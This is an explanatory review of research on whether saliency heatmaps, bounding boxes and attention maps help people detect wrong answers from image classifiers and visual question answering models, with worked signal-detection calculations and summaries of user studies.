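# Whether visual evidence highlights help people detect wrong model answers

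## What is a visual evidence highlight, and how can its help be measured?

A visual evidence highlight is a mark that an AI system adds to an image as evidence for its answer. It may be a heatmap over a photograph, an outline, a rectangle around an object, or a cited region of a scanned page. The idea is that people who can see where an answer comes from can check it, and will then accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

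Researchers have run many experiments on whether visual evidence highlights help people detect wrong model answers, but the results are hard to compare because the highlights come from very different processes and experimenters ask participants to do different tasks with them. Also, a highlight that makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, can appear to help them tell the two apart.

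### Heatmaps, boxes and cited regions

One photograph can illustrate all the main forms of visual evidence highlight. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed a picture of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap to a visual question answering model, which answers written questions about images. They asked it, "What color is the firehydrant?" Their method, Grad-CAM, produces a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each part of an image by its estimated influence on the model's output.

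The method works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layer after layer of small pattern detectors. By the last of these layers the network has turned the photograph into a stack of coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in two widely used networks of the time. Each grid, or feature map, records how strongly one learned pattern shows up in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM then proceeds as follows:

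1. Pick an answer, say "red", and take the raw score that the network gives it.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute how much that score would move if the cell's value rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map. This leaves one weight per map, and a large positive weight means that the pattern pushes the score for "red" up.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero. Only regions that count in favour of "red" remain.
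5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

If y is the score and A_k is the k-th feature map, the weight w_k is the average of ∂y/∂A_k over that map's cells. The heatmap is max(0, Σ w_k A_k).

The heat map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower body. The map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant. So the method will return a map for any answer it is given, and all three maps here look reasonable.

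The averaging in step 3 can highlight the wrong places. Suppose one feature map responds to red paint, both on the hydrant and on a car parked behind it. Both spots get the same weight, even if only the hydrant affected the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that this averaging sometimes makes Grad-CAM mark places the model did not use, and that Grad-CAM often produces bigger and smoother patches than it should. Designers can also draw the same scores as a heatmap, as contour lines or as a plain mask, and *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) found that this choice changed whether people thought a map lined up with the object.

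A box is easier to read than a heatmap, but it doesn't show how it was made. The rectangle around the hydrant might come from a human annotator or from an object detector, a separate model trained to find objects and draw boxes around them. It could also be derived from a saliency map. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its peak and drew a box around the largest patch.

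The newest form is the region citation, in which a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) writes the box's coordinates itself. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes a prompt to locate every object that fits a description and report the coordinates in JSON, a plain-text data format. For the hydrant, the reply could be the word "red" and four numbers, from which ordinary software draws the rectangle. *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, uses two corner points on a scale from 0 to 1000, while *DRAGON* (2026), a benchmark on diagrams, uses one corner plus a width and height in pixels. In both formats, the model generates the numbers just as it generates words, rather than taking them from the network's internal calculations, as Grad-CAM does with its scores.

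These boxes have quickly become more accurate. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked 17 vision-language models to find everyday and industrial objects from a description, and scored how well each box overlapped the true one at ten levels of strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.3%, and its successor Opus 5.5 reached 69.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 4.6% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 72.6%. At the most lenient level, where a box must overlap the true one by half, Opus 5.5 scored 91.1%. A current model that cites the hydrant will therefore usually draw a decent box around it. But the benchmark tested only whether models could find a described object, and did not test whether a box is related to why a model gave its answer.

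### What the mark is supposed to show

A rectangle around the hydrant can stand for at least three claims.

A highlight can mean that the model relied on a region of the photograph, which one can test by covering up the hydrant and seeing whether the answer changes. It can also mean that the region contains what a person needs to settle the question. One of these claims can be true when the other is false. For example, a model might answer "red" mainly because most hydrants in its training pictures were red. A box around the hydrant would then correctly show where the evidence is but wrongly suggest that the model relied on it.

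A highlight conveys the least when it only shows people where to look. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a colonoscopy experiment in which a green box framed the growth that doctors had to diagnose. In the first session, the doctors saw no diagnosis from the system, so the box marked which growth to judge without supporting any answer.

Viewers are rarely told which claim a highlight represents, and for region citations that depends on how developers built the system. *DRAGON* gives the model the question and the verified answer, then asks for the regions that justify the answer, so the boxes cannot have shaped it. In one *SciEGQA* test, a model picks the boxes first, software crops the page to them, and a second model answers from the crops, so anything the second model took from the page came from inside the boxes.

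Researchers call a highlight faithful if it shows what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a highlight, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

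Researchers test faithfulness mechanically, usually by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in score with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), which is weak but higher than the 0.220 reached by the best of the older methods they compared. Masking patches is also only a proxy for what the network does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations for language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

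Whether a highlight faithfully reflects a model's reasoning does not determine whether it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that shows a heatmap over the words. The heatmap marks random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It reveals nothing about the classifier's reasoning, yet users who trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps will make better decisions. A faithful highlight can also fail to help. If a model asked for a hydrant's colour relies on the right part of the hydrant but misreads the colour, the highlight will mark that part and give no sign of the error. Only an experiment with people can settle whether a highlight helps.

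### Four jobs for the person in the experiment

Such experiments give people different tasks. In a verification task, the participant sees the photograph, the answer "red" and perhaps a highlight, and decides whether the answer is right. In a second design, the participant sees the picture and a heatmap and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a third, people see the model's answer and classify the image themselves. In the fourth, people look over many images to detect a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to infer the hydrant's colour from the type of street.

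Skill at one of these jobs does not guarantee skill at another. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain why by separating the true answer, the model's answer, and the model's error, which is the mismatch between them. Explanations are mostly derived from the model, so they can help someone predict its output, even someone with no knowledge of the subject. Recognising an error also requires some idea of the true answer, which the explanation does not contain. For example, a heatmap on the hydrant's cap does not help a person who cannot tell red from yellow. Chen and colleagues prove, within their framework, that explanations cannot improve people's recognition of model errors unless people bring relevant intuitions of their own.

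Verifying and classifying are more closely related. When a person sees the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, the two tasks are effectively the same, since rejecting "yes" means answering "no". With more options they differ, because a person can be sure that "red" is wrong without knowing the right answer.

Flaw detection is less closely related to detecting a wrong answer, because it concerns a pattern over many images. A model with a flaw can still be right most of the time. Knowing that it relies on the street to choose a color is a reason for caution, but doesn't show whether this particular "red" is wrong.

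The tasks also differ in how much attention people pay to the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment participants guessed what the AI would decide, and in another they made the decision themselves with its help. The AI's explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People who guessed the AI's decision trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who made the decision themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues had expected the two tasks to give different results, because people must study the explanation to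 guess what the AI will say but can skim or skip it when making their own decision. Neither explanation marked the image, but the same reasoning applies to highlights. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found that highlights helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

A person who verifies answers can err by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). Either error is easy to reduce if the other is allowed to increase. For example, someone who rejects every answer never over-relies, but also rejects all the right answers.

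Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates skill from this kind of general leaning. It needs two numbers: the share of right answers that a person accepts and the share of wrong answers that the same person accepts. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells the two apart:

d′ = z(rate of accepting right answers) − z(rate of accepting wrong answers)

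Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. A person who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

Acceptance bias is a person's general readiness to accept answers. The usual measure, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, so a negative c means that the person leans towards accepting.

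Accuracy alone can miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. However, those who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The task involved no images, and the bias was towards reporting a theme rather than towards accepting the AI's answers. Still, the study shows how a display can change the kind of mistake people make without much change in the total number.

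Berger and colleagues calculate the two acceptance rates only over cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In a plain verification task, the rates cover every answer, including those the person would have given anyway, so the two versions of d′ are not interchangeable when comparing studies. Using their version, Berger and colleagues looked at 16 experimental conditions in which people had an explanation, 15 of them with text rather than images, and found no clear overall pattern in sensitivity or bias.

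### When does more acceptance pay?

Suppose a highlight adds G percentage points of accuracy on the model's right answers, because people reject fewer of them, and costs L points on its wrong answers, because people accept more of them. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. The change in overall accuracy is then

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(G + L). That threshold is the break-even accuracy. A highlight that improves people's judgement on right and wrong answers alike has no such threshold, because it helps at any level of model accuracy.

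In an invented example, a model is right 70% of the time. A highlight raises people's acceptance of its right answers from 80% to 90%, and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%.

| Invented example, per 1,000 answers | Without highlight | With highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 700) | 560 | 630 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 300) | 120 | 180 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
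| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 |

G is 10 and L is 20, so the break-even accuracy is 20/30, or about 67%. The model's accuracy is just above that, so overall accuracy rises by a point. But people have become more willing to accept answers, and no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their d′ has fallen slightly, and they now accept 50% more wrong answers. A study that reported only overall accuracy could still call the highlight a modest success.

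The mix of right and wrong answers alone can determine whether a highlight appears to help. The same highlight lowers accuracy by 5 points on a test set where half the answers are wrong, but raises it by 7 points when the model is right 90% of the time. These figures assume that people behave the same way in both settings, but frequent errors might make them more careful.

Overall accuracy can rise even when people stop checking answers. If a highlight persuaded everyone to accept every answer from the 90% model, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 90%, but people would catch none of the errors.

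Real data can follow the same pattern. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice where the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate where it was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure was more accurate overall, even though it let more of the AI's errors through.

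So far, both kinds of mistake have counted as equally bad, but often one is worse. A doctor who rejects a correct "no tumour" may order an unnecessary scan, while one who accepts a false "no tumour" may miss a cancer. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold becomes kL/(G + kL). In the invented example, the threshold rises from 67% to 80% when k is 2, and to 91% when k is 5. For the model that is right 70% of the time, the highlight does more harm than good once accepting a wrong answer is more than about 17% worse than rejecting a right one.

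## Do heatmaps help people spot an image classifier's mistakes?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of labels, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers are convenient for experiments because their answers are easy to mark right or wrong. Researchers have been showing people their heatmaps since at least 2016, with mixed results. Heatmaps can teach people something about how a classifier behaves. But they have little effect when people have to decide whether a particular label is right, and part of that effect is to make people more likely to accept the label.

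### What 68 user studies add up to

In February 2024, Müller searched the literature for experiments that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance with images. She found 68 user studies in 52 publications. She included only studies that used real maps from a real neural network, and excluded those that only asked people whether they trusted or liked an explanation. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared the maps with a condition that had no explanation. Among those 47, 55.3% reported some benefit from the maps, 29.8% some harm, and 70.2% some null result.

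These figures add up to 155% because a study counts once for each kind of outcome it reports. For example, an experiment would count in all three groups if it found that maps make people more accurate on pictures of cars, less accurate on pictures of birds, and no faster on either. Of the 47 studies, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a negative effect and 33 a null result, for a total of 73 entries.

The percentages also don't show how large the effects were. A small gain in one condition out of six counts as much as a large gain in all six, and Müller warns against reading much into the totals. She set no minimum standard of quality for the studies, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Some of the null results may therefore come from experiments too small to detect an effect. The counts do rule out that heatmaps reliably help or reliably harm.

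To find out what separates good results from bad ones, Müller sorted the studies by where the task directs people's attention. In what she calls AI-focused tasks, people judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or its accuracy. In image-focused tasks, they judge the picture with the AI's help. Maps helped with AI-focused tasks mostly when the AI's prediction was wrong, and often had no effect or hindered people when it was right. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the AI was right.

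Müller attributes the difference to what people need from a heatmap. A heatmap over the background helps people who are judging the AI, because it is a good clue that the AI has gone wrong. People who are judging the picture need to know which details matter, and a heatmap is a good guide to these only if the AI has found them. Müller also uses an idea from earlier studies, that people assume whatever is easy for them is easy for the AI. A strange-looking heatmap can correct that assumption, which would explain why heatmaps helped most when an AI misclassified something familiar.

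One exception involved a classifier that kept confusing two similar species of fox. Heatmaps of its decisions did not help people predict which species it would choose. Another is that AI developers have found heatmaps useful even when a model's answer is right, because the model may have reached it for a bad reason.

The evidence for the image-focused half of the pattern is also weaker than it looks. Müller cites one publication in which doctors diagnosed a disease and four about novices learning which features distinguish similar categories, but her own table lists two of those four as AI-focused.

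A bigger problem is that checking a label fits partly into each of her two groups, AI-focused and image-focused tasks. A person who accepts or rejects "lorikeet" is judging both the AI and the bird. Müller acknowledges that the distinction is slight. She classed one experiment on accepting or rejecting AI predictions as AI-focused, but classed an almost identical task, in which people matched a word to part of an image, as image-focused. We therefore can't clearly predict the results of verification tasks from her pattern, and need to look at the individual experiments.

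### Predicting what the classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the classifier's result on each. The classifier had found the animal in six, missed it in three, and wrongly detected one in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map next to each example.

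Participants did not see a heatmap of the test photograph, so the experiment measured what people can learn from heatmaps and apply to a new picture, not whether a heatmap helps them spot a mistake on the picture it explains.

Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted the classifier's output 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't and 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen pictures on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

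The maps seem to have helped mainly with the classifier's mistakes. People with maps correctly predicted 49.2% of its false alarms and 43.8% of its misses. Combined with the averages for all participants, these figures imply that people without maps correctly predicted about 45% and 30%, while both groups scored about 79% on the pictures the classifier got right. This fits Müller's pattern. But even with maps, people did worse than chance on the mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues also caution that they did not design the study to compare types of outcome, since they did not fully balance the order of the pictures.

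The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants had to name features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things one can point to in a picture, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% without maps. They also mentioned colour and background less often with maps. This shift has a drawback, because lighting or contrast can also influence a classifier, and a heatmap can't mark a property of the whole picture.

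Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that heatmaps can make people worse at guessing a classifier's wrong label. They showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that an algorithm had mislabeled it, and asked them which of five labels the algorithm had chosen. The other four were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made with three methods.

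In an experiment by Shen and Huang, workers who saw heatmaps guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who didn't. Workers had been allowed to take part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter version with separate groups and the same 200 pictures in each. Accuracy was lower overall, but workers with heatmaps still did worse, at 63% compared with 73%. In total, 150 workers took part.

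Shen and Huang also sorted the pictures by the likely cause of the error. In the stricter experiment, the damage was greatest in two groups:

| Likely cause of the classifier's error | Pictures | Correct guesses with maps | Correct guesses without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking object | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Misleading background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
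| Chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |

(The remaining six pictures probably had a wrong label in ImageNet itself.) The small gains in the bottom two rows were not statistically significant.

Surprisingly, the maps hurt performance when the background caused the error, which is where a heatmap ought to be most revealing. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be poor guides in exactly the cases where the classifier fails. The experiment's design may also have contributed. With four random labels among the five options, a person can often find the answer by asking which label looks most like the photograph, and five extra images, some of them mostly blacked out, could distract from that. Because workers saw all the maps at once, the experiment can't show whether a particular map caused the harm. And since everyone knew that the classifier was wrong, it measured how well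 people understand errors, not how well they detect them.

### Judging the picture with the classifier's help

In everyday use, people mostly want to get the answer right and care less about predicting the AI. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested how well people get the answer right by asking 1,058 of them to guess a person's age from a photograph. This task is useful because people and models are both fairly good at it and often disagree. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of them and less accurate on the other half.

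Some participants guessed alone, some saw the model's guess, and some saw that guess with one of three kinds of map. The accurate maps came from the model that had made the guess, and tended to mark the eyes and the lines of the face. The faulty maps came from a second model, which the researchers had trained to rely on the brightness of the background. The random maps marked blobs near the edge of the picture and were unrelated to any model or to the photograph. The guesses always came from the same model, so only the map differed.

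| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Model's guess and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Model's guess and faulty map | 8.5 |
| Model's guess and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's guess helped, but adding a map made no significant difference, whatever the map's quality. In another condition, Chu and colleagues showed no maps and introduced the model as a fallible teammate called Pat. The average error was 8.0 years, the same as with accurate maps.

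The average errors are in the expected order, from accurate maps to random ones. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, but it could easily have missed a difference of a few months, so a small benefit from accurate maps remains possible.

The result for faulty maps is more relevant to catching mistakes. If people used the maps to check the model, they should have moved away from its guess when the map marked a wall instead of a face. On average, they did not do so significantly, even when its guess was far off. Some participants did notice the problem, including one who wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

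People seem to be more sensitive to bad heatmaps when they have to predict a classifier's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. They did worse with uninformative maps than with no maps. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' point that people can skip an explanation when they make the decision themselves.

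### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used the closest thing to a pure verification task. They asked 320 people to decide whether the classifier ResNet-34 had labeled photographs correctly, showing them each photograph, its label and the classifier's confidence as a percentage. Half the participants saw everyday ImageNet pictures and half saw dogs from 120 breeds, which are much harder for most people.

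One group in each half had nothing more to go on. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of the picture that best preserves the classifier's score
- an "object map" from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the classifier
- three photographs from the training set that carry the predicted label and that the classifier treats as most similar to the picture

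Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, which is enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and acceptance bias (c). The figures below are for unaltered photographs, half with right labels and half with wrong ones.

| What participants saw besides the confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyday pictures** | | | | |
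| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| Grad-CAM map | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | −0.42 |
| Object map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | −0.36 |
| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| **Dog breeds** | | | | |
| Nothing | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM map | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
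| Object map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| Three similar photographs | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

On everyday pictures, people shown Grad-CAM maps accepted more right labels and slightly more wrong ones. Their sensitivity was slightly higher, but a difference of 0.13 is weak evidence with about 30 people in each group. People both accepted more right labels and rejected more wrong ones only when they were shown the similar photographs.

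The results were worse for dogs. People who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs accepted about nine percentage points more of the wrong labels, and about four points more of the correct ones, than people who saw only the confidence score. Even without an explanation, participants accepted more than half of the wrong breeds, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the labels against.

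The study also included adversarial images, which are photographs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier fails. All of the labels on these images were wrong. With everyday pictures, the similar photographs again helped, and people rejected 75.1% of the labels, about four percentage points more than with the confidence score alone. With dogs, both heatmaps and photographs tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The heatmaps marked a broad area of the dog's body rather than a distinguishing feature, and the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

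Across all the dog pictures, including adversarial ones, people shown similar photographs were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people shown only the confidence score. But when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in the full dog collection, people shown similar photographs were the most accurate, at 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%.

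Both results are correct, and they differ because the full collection and the experiment had different mixes of right and wrong labels. The classifier labels about 71% of the pictures in the full collection correctly and with high confidence. On these, people who saw similar photographs accepted 97.5% of labels, while people who didn't accepted 86.7%. That gain outweighs a good deal of over-reliance on the other pictures. Based on the rates in the table, the photographs help overall with dogs when the classifier is right more than about 66% of the time. It was right on about 77% of the full collection but only a third of the pictures in the experiment.

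The same reweighting makes heatmaps look better on everyday pictures. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise from 84.8% with only the confidence score to as much as 88.8% with a heatmap. But most of the improvement with Grad-CAM comes from easy pictures with right labels, where people accepted 98.0% of labels, up from 92.2%. The maps didn't help with the errors that are hardest to catch, which are wrong labels with high confidence scores. People rejected 40.2% of those labels with Grad-CAM maps and 43.2% without them.

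Expertise in machine learning did not obviously change this. In a follow-up with 11 researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar photographs. Both groups were tiny, and the follow-up had no group without an explanation.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate what people can learn from the map itself. They recruited 950 people for 19 small studies and hid the label names so that participants couldn't simply recognise the object. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a map for a single prediction and judged whether it was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of right predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones. With ImageNet pictures, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.15 for birds and 0.42 for ImageNet, so people learned very little from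 the maps about whether a prediction was right.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. Their data cannot quite establish that, because participants who were simply inclined to say yes would have produced similar figures. The study had no group without heatmaps, which would have had nothing to judge with the labels hidden, so the researchers compared participants' results with chance.

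Unfaithful maps do not fully explain the poor results. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores. Its heatmap shows those scores, so the map is faithful by design. Yet on ImageNet pictures, people believed 66.0% of its right predictions and 64.4% of its wrong ones.

In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. When asked instead to identify the classifier's prediction, they succeeded 53.6% of the time on the images it got wrong. On those images, the maps gave people some idea of the classifier's prediction but almost no idea of the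 correct label, which is the gap Chen and colleagues describe between predicting a model's output and recognising its errors.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for getting unreliable answers by asking people to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales. The criticism concerns a different kind of explanation from heatmaps, which Kim and colleagues also tested, in which a classifier matches parts of a picture to patches from its training images. It applies less to the four-way choice, where an answer is either right or wrong.

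### Why maps for right and wrong labels look alike

When a classifier makes a mistake, it has usually based its answer on the right object but misidentified it. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The Grad-CAM map marks the bird, as it would if the label were right. But the three similar photographs show lorikeets with blue and orange plumage that the bird in the picture doesn't have, so a person can notice the mismatch.

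*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a classifier that produces its own heatmaps, and tests it on photographs of birds. These maps also highlighted certain parts of the bird whether or not the prediction was correct, and their centre fell inside the box around the bird in 93.4% of cases. Most errors seemed to come from features that two species share.

There is also a mathematical reason. Many classifiers, ResNet-34 among them, compute a label's score in a simple way at the last step. They average each feature map over the whole picture, multiply each average by a weight for that label, and add everything up along with a constant. If v_k is the label's weight for feature map A_k, and b is the constant, the score is

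y = b + Σ v_k × average(A_k)

For a grid of N cells, the Grad-CAM weight w_k then equals v_k/N. Summing the heatmap over all its cells, before setting negative values to zero, gives y − b, so the heatmap shows how the score is spread over the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that for such networks the map is not independent evidence about the decision. A person who already knows the score learns only where it is spread, and that tends to follow the object whether the label is right or wrong.

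Chapagai and colleagues also tested by computer, without human participants, whether a heatmap's layout reveals errors. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each classifier. For every finding a classifier reported, they measured how strongly its heatmap concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a wrong one. A result of 50% means the map is useless as a warning.

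At the original hospital, the heatmaps scored 48% for one classifier and 52% for the other, while the classifiers' confidence scored 65% and 66%. The heatmaps were clearly informative for only one classifier at one site, Hanoi, where they scored 62% and confidence scored 69%. Adding the heatmap to an error detector that already used confidence never raised the detector's score by more than about one percentage point.

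The relationship between heatmaps and errors also differed between hospitals. For one classifier, among equally confident findings at the original hospital, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right. A radiologist who had learned from experience which heatmaps to distrust could therefore be misled after changing hospitals. However, a person might notice something that this measure of concentration misses, such as a heatmap on the wrong lung.

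Heatmaps help even less when a classifier overlooks something. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that maps for missed animals usually marked very little, because the method highlights evidence for a label and can't highlight evidence that is absent. Heatmaps do reveal errors when a classifier relies on something away from the object, such as the background, but this mainly helps people detect flaws over many pictures.

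### How far the results apply to newer classifiers

All five experiments on people used convolutional networks, most of them old. Alqaraawi and colleagues used VGG16, a design from 2014. ResNet-34 dates from 2015, and the Wide ResNet used to estimate ages dates from 2016. Older designs were also common in the studies Müller reviewed, of which 42.6% used some version of ResNet, 20.6% used VGG and 13.2% used Inception, another design from that period.

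Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare them with one another. Heatmap methods developed for convolutional networks do not always work well on transformers. One of the two classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues tested was a transformer, and its Grad-CAM maps were often spread almost evenly over the X-ray. On findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the brightest point of the transformer's map fell inside the outline 38% of the time, compared with 58% for the convolutional network's map. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline 89% of the time.

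Some recent studies with people have moved away from photographs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has participants learn to predict a simulated AI from heatmaps over line graphs, and varies how much of each heatmap is correct, from 100% down to 55%. This isolates the effect of heatmap quality better than the older experiments could. But participants predict the AI rather than catch its errors, so the study does not replicate Nguyen and colleagues' verification task with a modern classifier.

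A more accurate classifier would probably not make heatmaps better at exposing errors, because its remaining mistakes are likely to involve things that look alike, where heatmaps have helped least. But greater accuracy could make heatmaps look better in overall results, by lifting the classifier above the heatmaps' break-even accuracy.

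## Do attention maps help people judge answers to questions about images?

To answer a question about a picture, a model has to understand the question, find the right part of the picture and interpret what is there, and it can fail at any of these steps. Many of these models produce an attention map, a heatmap of how much weight the model gave each part of the picture when answering. Four studies tested whether these maps help people predict if a model will answer correctly. One found no benefit. Another found a large benefit, but its maps came with text that could give away the model's answer. A third found a significant benefit only on questions the model got wrong. The fourth found that maps often misled people by marking the right part of the picture when the model's answer was wrong.

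### What an attention map shows

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, describe a model that is typical of the period. It divides a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with a list of 2,048 numbers, f_i. It also turns the question into a list of numbers, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the question with each cell's description to get a relevance score s_i for that cell.
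2. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).
3. Multiply each cell's description by its weight and add the results together, which gives v = Σ α_i f_i.
4. Combine v with the question again and choose one of 3,000 possible answers.

The attention map is the set of weights α_i, drawn over the photograph. Researchers say that a model "attends to" the cells with large weights. Attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer, whereas Grad-CAM works backwards from an answer the model has already scored.

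This makes attention maps seem useful for checking answers. If someone asks for the colour of a fire hydrant and nearly all the weight is on a parked car, the model has taken little information from the hydrant, and its answer is suspect. Weight on the hydrant doesn't establish that the answer is right, because saliency maps, as Müller puts it, show where a model attends but not what it does with the information. At step 4, the model can still misread what it attended to or give the usual answer to such questions.

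### Predicting success without seeing the answer

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), online workers predicted whether a model called Vicki would correctly answer questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photographs, and made a prediction for each. The first 50 were for training and the last 50 were the test.

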